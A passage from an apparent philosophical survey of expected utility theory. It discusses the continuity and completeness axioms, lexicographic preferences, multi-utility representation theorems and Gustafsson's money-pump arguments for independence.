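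They reply that continuity is a requirement of rationality only if it is unreasonable to refuse the risk. The fact that most of us reasonably accept the risk does not show that refusing it is unreasonable. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, agrees, and adds that someone who goes back across the street for a dropped £5 note may not think of the possibility of being killed. In that case, their behaviour does not even show that they would knowingly accept the risk.

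A better objection is that repeated refusals are costly. Suppose someone turns down a dollar because it comes with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and does so a million times. They have given up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This answer defends someone who would accept the million dollars in one package with the combined risk. But the survival-first agent would refuse the package too, and the answer doesn't defend that refusal because it is a single decision.

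The refusals also extend further than the candy example suggests. Hardly any two courses of action carry exactly the same risk of death, so candy would almost never affect what the survival-first agent chooses. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make the general point that, under lexicographic preferences, even the smallest loss of expected value on the first dimension outweighs any gain on the second. One can find this implausible and still think it reasonable to refuse a risk of death for one more candy bar.

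Stefánsson gives a larger-scale example with the same structure. Let Y be a fantastic future for humanity, X the same future with one person living an extra minute of happy life, and Z an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A social planner might refuse every gamble between X and Z. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which tells us to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, requires the planner to refuse them.

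### From small losses to disasters

Another argument for continuity starts from cases where the axiom seems harmless. Larry Temkin considers a series of incomes that begins above $1 million a year and falls one dollar at a time to nothing. Continuity looks obvious for neighbouring incomes, since a good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a risk of losing one. But it also seems that no chance of one more dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argues that these two judgements conflict if "at least as good as" is transitive and replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's value.

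Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in Temkin's proof. Temkin assumed that the value of a lottery is its expected utility, and continuity follows from that assumption alone, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz gave a better proof, which works as follows for five outcomes, a to e, ordered from best to worst.

1. Continuity for neighbours gives b ∼ apc, c ∼ brd and d ∼ cse, for some probabilities p, r and s strictly between 0 and 1.
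2. Replace d in the second lottery by the equally good cse. Now c is as good as a lottery that includes a risk of e.
3. Replace c in the first lottery by the lottery from step 2. Now b is as good as a lottery whose best prize is a and which includes a risk of e.

The risk of e is (1 − p)(1 − r)(1 − s), or 1/8 if each probability is 1/2. With about a million steps instead of three, the risk would be extremely small, but still above zero. So a person with a very good income must regard that income as just as good as some gamble that risks destitution for a gain of at most a dollar.

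This lottery also has intermediate prizes, so the result is not quite continuity for the extreme case. Stefánsson credits K. K. Jensen with deriving the full axiom from continuity for neighbours, transitivity and independence. He reaches it without independence by assuming that changes in the odds can offset small changes in the prizes. For example, if the bad prize in a gamble gets one step worse, a somewhat higher chance of the good prize can make up for it. By lowering the bad prize one step at a time, he again arrives at a gamble that carries a risk of the worst outcome but is as good as getting the second-best outcome for certain, so giving up independence is not enough to avoid the conclusion.

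For survival and candy, the argument's first premise can fail, because no series of small losses leads from life to death if survival is a separate dimension with only two values. This objection is harder to make for income, which falls by a dollar at every step. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz instead deny that continuity holds between all neighbours in the series. Somewhere in the series, an income stops being satisfactory, and at that point a person might reasonably refuse any risk of an unsatisfactory life for the chance of one more dollar. If the border is vague, continuity doesn't definitely fail at any particular step, which is why it seems to hold at every step. They compare this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

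Giving one dollar such importance is odd, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention the objection that it would be irrational when the differences are so small. They reply that people care whether a life is satisfactory, and not only how it compares with the alternatives. This reply seems to show that violating continuity can be intelligible. But the argument from neighbours still shows a drawback. Someone who cares about a single continuous quantity such as income, and refuses any risk of disaster for a small gain, must have a sharp or vague threshold somewhere.

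Stefánsson accepts a threshold between catastrophic and other outcomes and restricts the principles so that they do not apply across it. He also suggests that a large enough improvement might compensate for some risk of catastrophe, and finds it too extreme to hold that none could. The survival-first agent takes that extreme view, since no number of candy bars would change their mind.

### Souring continuity

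Almost every money pump, including the upfront pump against cyclic preferences, relies on souring continuity, the condition that if X ≻ Y, then X⁻ ≻ Y for some souring X⁻ of X. Neither souring continuity nor the Archimedean axiom implies the other. For example, the survival-first agent satisfies only souring continuity if we replace their candy with money, which they can divide as finely as they like and want to leave to their heirs if they die. If they prefer X to Y because X offers a better chance of survival, they still prefer X after paying any sum of money. If the chances are equal and X offers $10 more on average, they still prefer X after paying $5. They violate the Archimedean axiom because they refuse any risk of death, however small, for an extra dollar.

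For the converse, suppose an expected utility maximiser values each cent at 1 unit of utility and likes tea better than coffee by 0.4 units. Suppose also that the only way to make either drink worse is to charge for it, and that the smallest possible charge is one cent. Tea for one cent is 0.6 units worse than free coffee, so the agent prefers coffee to every soured version of tea. This violates souring continuity, although the agent satisfies the Archimedean axiom, as all expected utility maximisers do.

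Gustafsson deals with such agents by making the payment a matter of chance. The tea drinker would accept a one-in-four chance of paying a cent, an expected loss of 0.25 units, to get tea instead of coffee. The exploiter then receives the cent only some of the time, but still risks nothing. The argument therefore requires only the weaker principle that XpX⁻ ≻ Y for some souring X⁻ and some p below 1.

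Unlike souring continuity itself, the weaker principle follows from the four axioms, provided that the agent prefers X to some souring X⁻. If X⁻ ≻ Y, we can set p at 0. If Y ≻ X⁻, then X ≻ Y ≻ X⁻, and the Archimedean axiom gives a p for which XpX⁻ ≻ Y. If X⁻ ∼ Y, independence gives XpX⁻ ≻ X⁻ for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and XpX⁻ ≻ Y follows by transitivity. The survival-first agent also satisfies the weaker principle, so the principle does not imply the Archimedean axiom.

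Some agents violate both souring continuity and the Archimedean axiom. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, discuss people who prefer bets with known odds. Suppose one such person ranks bets by expected money and uses this preference only to break exact ties. They can take a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn, either from an urn that is half red or from an urn of unknown composition for which their best estimate is also one half. They prefer the known urn but would switch if it cost a penny more, so souring continuity fails if money is the only means of payment. The Archimedean axiom also fails, because mixing the bet on the known urn with any chance of getting nothing lowers its expected value below $50, and the person then prefers the unknown urn.

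| Agent | Souring continuity | Archimedean axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility, can pay any small sum | Holds | Holds |
| Survival first, money second | Holds | Fails |
| Maximises expected utility, smallest payment too large | Fails | Holds |
| Money first, known odds second | Fails | Fails |

The two lexicographic agents rank money differently. The survival-first agent ranks it last, so they can pay for what matters more to them. The other agent ranks money above the preference that a payment is supposed to measure, so any payment outweighs that preference.

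Elga and Gustafsson assume souring continuity, which excludes some of these tie-breaking agents from their argument. They do not count the excluded agents as sensitive to ambiguity, because the agents' rational behaviour matches that of some expected utility maximisers. For example, someone who cares only about money is indifferent between the two urns and may choose the known one every time.

### Can choices refute continuity?

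Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016) discuss a 1998 experiment in which subjects were offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. If an expected utility maximiser values money in proportion to its amount and refuses the offer, they must consider death worse than losing about $220 trillion. This figure is enormous but finite, so the refusal is compatible with continuity.

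Any finite number of refusals is compatible with expected utility maximisation. Suppose the survival-first agent turns down a second candy bar at risks of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. An expected utility maximiser who values survival at two billion candy bars would make the same choices. If the agent then refuses a risk of one in a trillion, we can raise the value of survival to two trillion candy bars.

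More generally, take any finite list of choices by an agent who ranks survival first and candy second. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in the chance of survival between two options the agent compared, and let D be the largest difference in the expected number of bars. If M is greater than D/δ, a utility of M for survival plus 1 for each bar ranks every pair on the list as the agent does. When the chances of survival differ, the difference contributes at least Mδ to expected utility, which is more than D, the most that candy can contribute. When the chances are equal, the ranking depends only on the expected number of bars. The same method works for longer lists of priorities. By a theorem of Melvin Hausner, all agents who satisfy suitable forms of the other three axioms have lexicographic preferences of this sort, and ordinary expected utility is the case with a single priority.

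So no finite set of choices by such an agent can refute continuity, because a violation requires the agent to refuse the gamble at every probability. But a single gamble that the agent prefers to Y establishes the first Archimedean condition for those three prospects.

Even an infinite record of choices might not be enough to show that an agent violates continuity. Elga and Gustafsson's point about tie-breakers also applies to the survival-first agent, whose choices all match those of someone who cares only about survival, is indifferent between one candy bar and two, and happens to take more candy whenever the risks are equal. To establish a violation, we would have to know that the survival-first agent really prefers two bars, and the agent will never show this by accepting a greater risk of death to get the second one.

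Evidence about how an agent decides could settle whether their preferences are continuous. If a preference is a disposition to rank options in a certain way, as Gustafsson proposes, then someone who always compares risks of death first, and considers nothing else if they differ, has discontinuous preferences whatever choices they have faced. Souring continuity is easier to test when there is a smallest possible payment. If we know that someone prefers tea to coffee, and that the only way to make the tea option worse is for them to pay at least a cent, their refusal to pay a cent to have tea instead of coffee is a counterexample.

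Continuity is therefore "technical" in the sense that an agent who violates it with lexicographic preferences can behave just like an expected utility maximiser with very large utilities over any finite series of choices. But how large M must be depends on the list of choices. For any fixed M, the expected utility maximiser would accept a small enough risk of death for a candy bar, while the survival-first agent would not. Money-pump arguments cover every possible decision problem, including those with arbitrarily small risks, so continuity is not a mere convenience in these arguments.

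## What each axiom contributes to the expected utility theorem

One way to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is to compare every prize with gambles between the best prize and the worst. Suppose an agent can receive $0, $40 or $100 and prefers more money to less. Let G(p) be the gamble that gives $100 with probability p and $0 otherwise. The utility of $40 is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between $40 and G(p). To prove the theorem, we must show that exactly one such probability exists and that the expected utilities we calculate from it match all the agent's other preferences.

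### The calibration proof

1. By independence, G(p) ≻ G(q) whenever p > q. The agent prefers $100 to $0, so they also prefer any chance of $100 to $0. Lowering the chance from p to q amounts to replacing G(p) by $0 with some probability, which makes it worse.
2. Let t be the lower end of the range of probabilities at which G(p) ≻ $40. By step 1 and transitivity, the agent prefers G(p) to $40 at every probability above t, and at none below it.
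3. By continuity, the agent has no strict preference at t itself. If they preferred G(t) to $40, they would also prefer some gamble with a slightly lower chance of $100 to $40, so t would not be the lower end. If they preferred $40 to G(t), they would also prefer $40 to some gamble with a slightly higher chance of $100, but step 2 gives the opposite preference.
4. By completeness, an agent with no strict preference between $40 and G(t) is indifferent between them, so there is no gap at the threshold. By step 1, they cannot also be indifferent at any other probability. Suppose t is 0.6. Then u($0) = 0, u($40) = 0.6 and u($100) = 1.
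5. By independence, we can replace $40 with G(0.6) inside any prospect. Let L give $40 with probability 1/2, $100 with probability 1/4 and $0 with probability 1/4. After the replacement, the chance of $100 is 1/4 + (1/2 × 0.6) = 0.55, so L ∼ G(0.55). The expected utility of L is also 0.55.

Every prospect is therefore exactly as good as the gamble G(p) whose p equals the prospect's expected utility, and by step 1 the agent ranks these gambles by p. The agent prefers $40 for certain to L, although L pays $45 on average, because the $40 has an expected utility of 0.6 and L has only 0.55.

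Step 5 uses more than independence, because that axiom covers only strict preferences and the replacement starts from an indifference. Let L(q) be L with G(q) in place of $40. If q is above 0.6, then G(q) ≻ $40, so L(q) ≻ L by independence. Suppose the agent preferred L to L(0.6). By continuity, they would also prefer L to L(q) for some q slightly above 0.6, which contradicts L(q) ≻ L. A similar argument excludes the opposite preference, so L ∼ L(0.6) by completeness. Since this argument uses both continuity and completeness, writers who drop either axiom usually replace independence with strong independence, which requires that, for every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if XpZ ≽ YpZ.

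### Without completeness

Now suppose the agent prefers G(p) to $40 when p is above 0.7, prefers $40 when p is below 0.5, and cannot rank the two when p is from 0.5 to 0.7. Step 4 fails because the agent there neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Step 5 also fails because no gamble G(p) is exactly as good as $40.

We can still describe the agent with two utility functions, one with u($40) = 0.5 and one with u($40) = 0.7. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when both functions give X at least as high an expected utility. L has expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and $40 has 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent still prefers $40 to L. But the agent no longer ranks L against G(0.55), whose expected utility is 0.55 on both functions, higher than L's on the first and lower on the second.

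The best and worst prizes still provide a scale for utility. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, uses them to define lower and upper bounds on utility, which here are 0.5 and 0.7. With three prizes, these bounds settle every comparison. With more prizes they may not, because they leave out how the utilities of different prizes vary together across the set of utility functions. Suppose that $40 in cash, $40 by bank transfer and a concert ticket all have the same bounds, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent is indifferent between the cash and the transfer if every function in the set gives them the same utility, but has a gap between the cash and the ticket if some functions put the ticket above the cash and others put it below.

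Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the general result in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001; journal version 2004). Let the prizes form a compact metric space, such as all the amounts from $0 to $100. Suppose the preferences are reflexive and transitive, satisfy independence and are continuous in this sense: if X₁ ≽ Y₁, X₂ ≽ Y₂ and so on, and the two sequences of prospects converge to X and Y, then X ≽ Y. Then there is a set of continuous utility functions, called a multi-utility representation, such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y.

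If there are finitely many prizes, the closed-set form of continuity is enough. Dubra and colleagues asked whether it is enough in general, and McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) proved in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that it is not. It is enough if the space of prospects has finite or countably infinite dimension, where the dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which prospects can differ. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy strong independence and the closed-set form but have no multi-utility representation. For these spaces, McCarthy and colleagues add a condition that limits how many different orders of magnitude the agent's preferences can have, and prove that it is sufficient, though not necessary.

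A multi-utility representation is less unique than a single utility function. Even if we fix u($0) at 0 and u($100) at 1, we can describe the same agent with two functions that give $40 the values 0.5 and 0.7, with three that give it 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, or with one function for every number from 0.5 to 0.7. These sets are equivalent because if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y at both ends of the interval, it also does at every point between them. In general, two sets of functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone, as Dubra and colleagues proved for their setting and McCarthy and colleagues for abstract prospects. To generate the cone, we include the constant functions, multiply functions by positive numbers, sum them and include all limits. An agent therefore has no definite number of utility functions. There is also no privileged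 average of them, since we can rescale each function separately.

An older approach keeps a single utility function, which contains less information. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that, with finitely many prizes and a weak continuity condition, there is a utility function u such that X ≻ Y implies EU(X) > EU(Y), and X ∼ Y implies EU(X) = EU(Y). The converse can fail. In the example, u($40) can be any number strictly between 0.5 and 0.7. But from u($40) = 0.6 alone, we would conclude that the agent prefers G(0.65) to $40, when they have no ranking. Anyone who cites Aumann's paper also needs the correction, Aumann (1964), which has the same title. Theorem B, a different theorem in the original paper, is false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger continuity conditions.

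The phrase "the agent has a utility function" is therefore ambiguous when preferences may be incomplete. On Aumann's reading, it means that an agent who maximised the expected value of u would never choose against the original agent's preferences. The original agent need not maximise the expected value of u, and may choose differently from the maximiser when they have no preference.

The two approaches also treat the ends of the interval differently. The multi-utility representation includes the function with u($40) = 0.5, which gives $40 and L the same expected utility even though the agent strictly prefers $40. This function is therefore not a utility function in Aumann's sense. Evren (2012) observes that the representation in Dubra and colleagues' theorem typically includes some functions that do not respect all strict preferences. Evren characterises the preferences that a compact set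 of functions can represent without this defect, but needs a different continuity axiom to do so.

### Without continuity

Suppose the agent's preferences are again complete, but the agent needs $40 tonight for a medicine without which they will die. They compare prospects first by the chance of getting at least $40 and, if those chances are equal, by the chance of getting $100. They prefer $40 to G(p) for every p below 1, since G(p) then carries some risk of death. At p = 1, the gamble is $100 for certain, which they strictly prefer to $40. The threshold t is therefore 1, but the agent is not indifferent there, so step 3 fails and no gamble G(p) is exactly as good as $40.

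Each prize now needs two numbers, in order of priority:

| Prize | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | 1 | 0 |
| $100 | 1 | 1 |

We evaluate a prospect by taking the expected value of each column. L has a 3/4 chance of at least $40 and a 1/4 chance of $100, so its pair is (3/4, 1/4). The pair for G(p) is (p, p). The agent prefers L to every G(p) with p below 3/4, because L has the higher first number. At p = 3/4 the first numbers are equal, and the agent prefers G(3/4) because its second number is higher. Strong independence still holds, because mixing a third prospect into two others with the same probability does not change the first column in which they differ, or which of them is higher there.

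Hausner (1954), building on joint work with J. G. Wendel, proved that if we drop only continuity, preferences can still be represented by a ranked list of expected utilities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) give a general version in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*. A transitive and reflexive preference relation is complete and strongly independent if and only if such a list represents it. With n prizes, the list needs at most n − 1 numbers, and with infinitely many prizes it may be infinite. The Archimedean axiom holds exactly when a single number is enough.

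The first number, like an ordinary utility, is unique up to the choice of zero point and scale. We can rescale the second number separately and add any fixed multiple of the first number to it. For example, multiplying the second column by 0.6 and adding 0.4 times the first column turns the pair for $40 into (1, 0.4) and leaves the other two pairs unchanged. The new pairs represent the same preferences, although they seem to show a modest interest in money. Differences in the second number are meaningful only between prospects with the same first number.

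### Without either axiom

An agent may have gaps and also treat some prizes as infinitely more important than others. Suppose the agent in the last example is not sure how to regard the medicine. On one view it is vital, and the table gives the right utilities. On the other it is only useful, and u($40) = 0.6. The agent ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if both views do. They then prefer $40 to G(p) up to p = 0.6, have no ranking between p = 0.6 and p = 1, and prefer the $100 at p = 1. An agent with gaps but no infinite priorities would prefer G(p) to $40 for some p below 1, but this agent does not.

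McCarthy and colleagues prove that for any agent whose preferences satisfy transitivity, reflexivity and strong independence, there is a set of ranked lists of expected utilities such that X ≽ Y exactly when every list in the set puts X at least as high as Y. They credit an earlier proof for finitely many prizes to Dino Borie. First, they show that we can fill the gaps in any strongly independent preference relation in ways that preserve strong independence, and that the agent's actual preferences are those that appear however we fill the gaps. Second, each completed relation has a ranked list, by the theorem on dropping continuity alone. Without completeness, we therefore need several ways of evaluating prospects, and without continuity, each of these may need several numbers. The numbers are still expected values, because that feature comes from independence.

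Transitivity can be removed too. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella 2015) shows that strong independence and reflexivity alone still give an expected utility representation, but one that uses groups of utility functions, called coalitions. X ≽ Y holds exactly when every coalition has at least one function that gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If preferences are transitive and continuous, each coalition needs only one member, which gives the multi-utility representation again. If they are complete and continuous but perhaps not transitive, any two coalitions must share a member.

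For instance, if the functions with u($40) = 0.5 and u($40) = 0.7 form a single group, the agent now ranks X at least as high as Y when either function does. The agent is indifferent between $40 and G(0.55), and between $40 and G(0.65), but prefers G(0.65) to G(0.55). The interval that earlier represented a gap now represents an intransitive indifference. Van Hees and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the small-improvement test, where a complete but intransitive ranking could also explain the answers about law and the clarinet.

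### How continuity can force completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences can rarely satisfy both the Archimedean and the closed-set forms of continuity. Completeness and continuity are therefore less separate than they look when we remove one at a time.

The conflict arises at the upper end of the gap, which is 0.7 for the agent whose gap runs from 0.5 to 0.7. This agent prefers G(p) to $40 at every probability above 0.7, so the closed-set form implies that G(0.7) ≽ $40. It also implies that the probabilities at which $40 ≽ G(p) stop at 0.5. The preference at 0.7 is therefore strict, and G(0.7) ≻ $40 ≻ $0. The Archimedean form then requires that the agent also prefer some gamble to $40 that has slightly less than a 0.7 chance of $100, but such gambles lie inside the gap.

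The same contradiction arises for an interval of any positive width and for any other prospect in place of $40. So if there is a best and a worst prize, an agent who satisfies strong independence, transitivity and both forms of continuity has a single threshold for each prospect, and their preferences are complete.

The agent with two utility functions avoids the contradiction by violating the Archimedean form, as the career-chooser who scored both income and music did. A simpler case, with the two expected utilities in brackets, is X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (0, −1). X ≻ Y ≻ Z, but the second expected utility of XpZ is −(1 − p), which is negative for every p below 1, so XpZ ≻ Y fails however small the risk of Z. McCarthy and colleagues generalize the example to prospects that can take any values on each of one or more independent utilities. In this version, the closed-set form always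 holds, but the Archimedean form holds only if there is just one utility.

Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, states the conflict as a theorem that does not need a best or a worst prize. Let there be finitely many prizes, and let ≽ be a reflexive and transitive relation on the prospects that satisfies strong independence and contains at least one strict preference. If it satisfies any two of the following conditions, it satisfies the third:

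- Herstein–Milnor: for all X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities p at which XpY ≽ Z is closed.
- Archimedean: for all X, Y and Z, if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ Y for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Completeness.

Dubra's Archimedean condition is stronger than the usual one, which requires Z to be worse than Y. Dubra's allows Z to be any prospect, including one the agent cannot rank against Y.

In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) extend Dubra's theorem to infinitely many prizes. They also show that the usual Archimedean axiom, the closed-set form of continuity and strong independence together imply that comparability is an equivalence relation, so if the agent can rank X against Y and Y against Z, they can rank X against Z. The prospects then fall into separate classes, with a complete ranking inside each class and no rankings between classes.

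Someone has preferences of this kind if they rank careers by income, but only when the careers offer exactly the same amount of music. These preferences are incomplete but satisfy both usual forms of continuity. They violate Dubra's stronger condition, because mixing in even a tiny chance of a career with more music makes the comparison impossible. But they are very different from the preferences of the woman choosing between law and the clarinet. McCarthy and Mikkola point out that, in realistic cases, someone who cannot rank two options can easily imagine a third that is better than both. The woman might prefer a career with a lawyer's income and a clarinettist's music to either of the original careers. Comparability would then be an equivalence relation only if she could also rank the original two. Similarly, if there is a best prize, every prospect is comparable with it, so comparability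 is an equivalence relation only if all prospects are comparable with each other.

These results derive from a theorem in Schmeidler (1971), *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*. The theorem applies to options of any kind and doesn't require probabilities or independence. It requires the options to form a connected topological space, meaning that we cannot split them into two nonempty open sets with no option in common. Let ≽ be a reflexive and transitive relation on such a space, with at least one strict preference. Suppose that, for every option Y, the set of options at least as good as Y and the set of options at most as good as Y are closed, and the set of options strictly better than Y and the set of options strictly worse than Y are open. Then ≽ is complete.

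*A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) separates the proof into a part about order and a part about topology. Suppose V and W are unranked and X is better than both.

1. Any option that is at least as good as both V and W is strictly better than both. If it were only as good as V, then V would be at least as good as W by transitivity, and they would not be unranked.
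2. So the options at least as good as both are the same as the options strictly better than both. The first description makes this set closed, and the second makes it open.
3. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both closed and open. This set is not empty, because X is in it, and it is not the whole space, because V is not in it. So V and W cannot be unranked.

The same reasoning excludes an unranked pair with a common inferior. A second use of connectedness shows that, if there is any strict preference, every unranked pair would have either a common superior or a common inferior. Dubra showed that, under strong independence, the two conditions on probabilities give the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem needs.

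McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an "impossibility result". They mention that it could serve as a new argument for completeness, or even against strong independence, since both forms of continuity seem to express the same idea, that no difference in value is infinitesimal compared with another. The argument for completeness looks weak in the two-utility example. X, Y and Z differ by finite amounts, and the Archimedean form fails only because X and Y are exactly equal on the second utility, where X therefore has no advantage to make up for a risk of Z. If X were (1, 0.01) instead, the agent would prefer XpZ to Y at every p above about 0.990. Someone with finite utilities can therefore reject the Archimedean form for exact ties and still deny that anything is infinitely better than anything else.

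We can also keep the Archimedean form of continuity and give up the closed-set form, as Evren does. An agent who strictly prefers one prospect to another only when it is higher on both utilities satisfies the first form but not the second. A proof that assumes both forms as technical conveniences is unlikely to show anything about agents with gaps in their preferences, because the two assumptions together exclude almost all such agents.

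A third option is to change how strict and weak preference relate to each other. Karni and Vierø start from strict preference and define X as weakly preferred to Y if every prospect strictly preferred to X is also strictly preferred to Y. Consider again X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, 0), and an agent who strictly prefers one prospect to another only when it is higher on both utilities. The agent does not strictly prefer X to Y, because they are equal on the second utility. But anything higher than X on both utilities is also higher than Y on both, so X is weakly preferred to Y, while Y is not weakly preferred to X. This violates an assumption in the first step of Schmeidler's proof, that X is strictly preferred to Y whenever X is weakly preferred to Y and Y is not weakly preferred to X. Karni showed in 2011 that, under these definitions, preferences can satisfy both continuity conditions and still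 be incomplete.

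## Where money-pump derivations use completeness and continuity

Representation theorems take the axioms as given, whereas Gustafsson tries to establish them with money pumps. He argues first for completeness, then for transitivity, independence and continuity, and the later arguments use the earlier axioms as premises. If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other three axioms each lose a premise.

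Besides the independence axiom and strong independence, Gustafsson considers a weaker version, which only requires that if X ≻ Y, the agent does not prefer YpZ to XpZ.

| Target of the argument | Assumes completeness | Assumes souring continuity | Earlier results it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity (no cycle of strict preferences) | No | Yes | None |
| Strong acyclicity (no cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one) | No | Yes | Acyclicity |
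| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Acyclicity |
| Independence, no-reversal version | No | Yes | None |
| Independence axiom | Yes | Yes | No-reversal version, transitivity |
| Strong independence | Yes | Yes | No-reversal version, transitivity |
| Continuity (Archimedean) | Yes | Yes | Transitivity, independence axiom |

These arguments all use souring continuity, not the Archimedean axiom, as a premise, so they do not cover an agent who prefers known odds only as a tie-breaker and will not pay even a cent for them.

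Where the table has "No" for completeness, a violation consists entirely of rankings, so the agent has a definite preference at each step of the pump. Where it has "Yes", some violations contain a preferential gap, so Gustafsson uses completeness to exclude those and builds pumps only for the rest.

### The independence pump

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because both options are risky and the first has the larger prize. Gustafsson adapts this example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

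Let A be the sure $1 million, B the 1/2 chance of $3 million, C nothing, and p = 2/3. Then BpC is a 1/3 chance of $3 million and ApC is a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The agent prefers A to B but prefers BpC to ApC, which is a reversal.

To exploit the agent, we can give them BpC as a ticket that pays out in two stages. First, someone rolls a die. If it shows 5 or 6, the ticket is worthless. If it shows 1 to 4, the ticket becomes a coin flip for $3 million. An exploiter announces two offers in advance:

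1. Before the roll, the agent may pay $100, and the exploiter will then leave them alone.
2. If the agent has not paid and the die shows 1 to 4, they may swap the coin flip for $1 million.

| Plan | Die shows 1 to 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Coin flip for $3 million | Nothing |
| Pay $100 | Coin flip for $3 million, less $100 | Loss of $100 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | $1 million | Nothing |

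The agent would accept the second offer, because it is a choice between A and B. They foresee this, so they know that refusing to pay will give them a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Paying $100 will give them a 1/3 chance of $3 million. By souring continuity, they still prefer the chance of $3 million if the payment is small enough. We can suppose that $100 is small enough, so they pay. Whatever the die shows, they are $100 worse off than if they had refused both offers, and the exploiter never has to provide the million.

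The agent pays to prevent a swap that they would later want to make. The argument requires foresight and souring continuity. It also requires decision-tree separability, because the agent ignores their earlier plans when they consider the swap. It does not require completeness, since the agent will still pay however many gaps they have elsewhere in their preferences.

This pump requires the agent to rank A against B, but the best-known counterexample to independence, due to Maurice Allais, includes no such ranking. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson gives a separate pump for these preferences, and it also works without completeness.

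In a version with small payments, a coin toss decides what the agent holds. If it lands heads, they hold the 11 per cent chance of $1 million and would pay $2 to swap it for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. If it lands tails, they hold the three-way gamble and would pay $2 to swap it for the sure million. Before the toss, the agent's overall chances are the same with or without these swaps: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. The agent foresees paying $2 for the same chances, so they pay the exploiter $1 before the toss to go away.

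This step assumes that the agent prefers losing $1 to losing $2 when the chances are otherwise the same. Defenders of the Allais preferences can hardly object to this assumption. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, who defends those preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

### From a reversal to a tie or a gap

Excluding reversals is not enough to derive expected utility theory, even with the other three axioms. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the versions of independence differ significantly in how far they support the theory and in the assumptions needed to defend them.

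Suppose the agent still prefers the sure million to the coin flip for $3 million, but is indifferent between a 1/3 chance of $3 million and a 2/3 chance of $1 million. This violates the independence axiom without being a reversal. Gustafsson turns it into a reversal by making the million slightly smaller:

1. By souring continuity, the agent also prefers some slightly smaller sum, say $999,000, to the coin flip.
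2. They prefer a 2/3 chance of $1 million to a 2/3 chance of $999,000.
3. By transitivity, they prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $999,000.

Steps 1 and 3 form a reversal with $999,000 in place of $1 million, so the pump works as before. Step 3 needs completeness because it relies on transitivity, and Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Strong acyclicity doesn't need completeness, but it implies only that the agent does not rank the 2/3 chance of $999,000 as high as the 1/3 chance of $3 million. The agent might have no ranking between the two.

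An agent with a gap in place of the indifference prefers the sure million to the coin flip but cannot rank a 1/3 chance of $3 million against a 2/3 chance of $1 million. They would accept the swap after a good roll, so refusing to pay still gives them a 2/3 chance of $1 million. But if they remain unable to rank the two options when keeping the ticket costs $100, they do not prefer paying to refusing. They may therefore refuse and end up with something they do not consider worse than their original ticket. Replacing the million with $999,000 doesn't force them to pay either, because they may also be unable to rank this slightly worse option against the ticket.

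Gustafsson uses completeness to exclude this agent. The agent is permitted to pay, but not required to, so the pump does not force a loss.

The exploiter can do better by adding a second offer. If the agent refuses to pay $100, the exploiter offers to leave for $200 instead, still before the roll. Suppose the gap remains after this payment too. At the second offer, the agent may either pay $200 or refuse and end up with the 2/3 chance of $1 million. By refusing the first offer, they risk paying $200 for a ticket they could have kept for $100, and they cannot gain anything they prefer to the ticket less $100. Gustafsson holds that rationality forbids such a risk. If this principle, which he calls precaution, is correct, the agent must pay the $100.

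But Gustafsson's argument for completeness uses the same principle, so the longer pump gives no independent reason to exclude the gap. Someone who has refused to pay $100 and can rely on themselves not to pay $200 afterwards has an obvious reason to reject precaution, and by rejecting it they can escape both pumps.

### Transitivity

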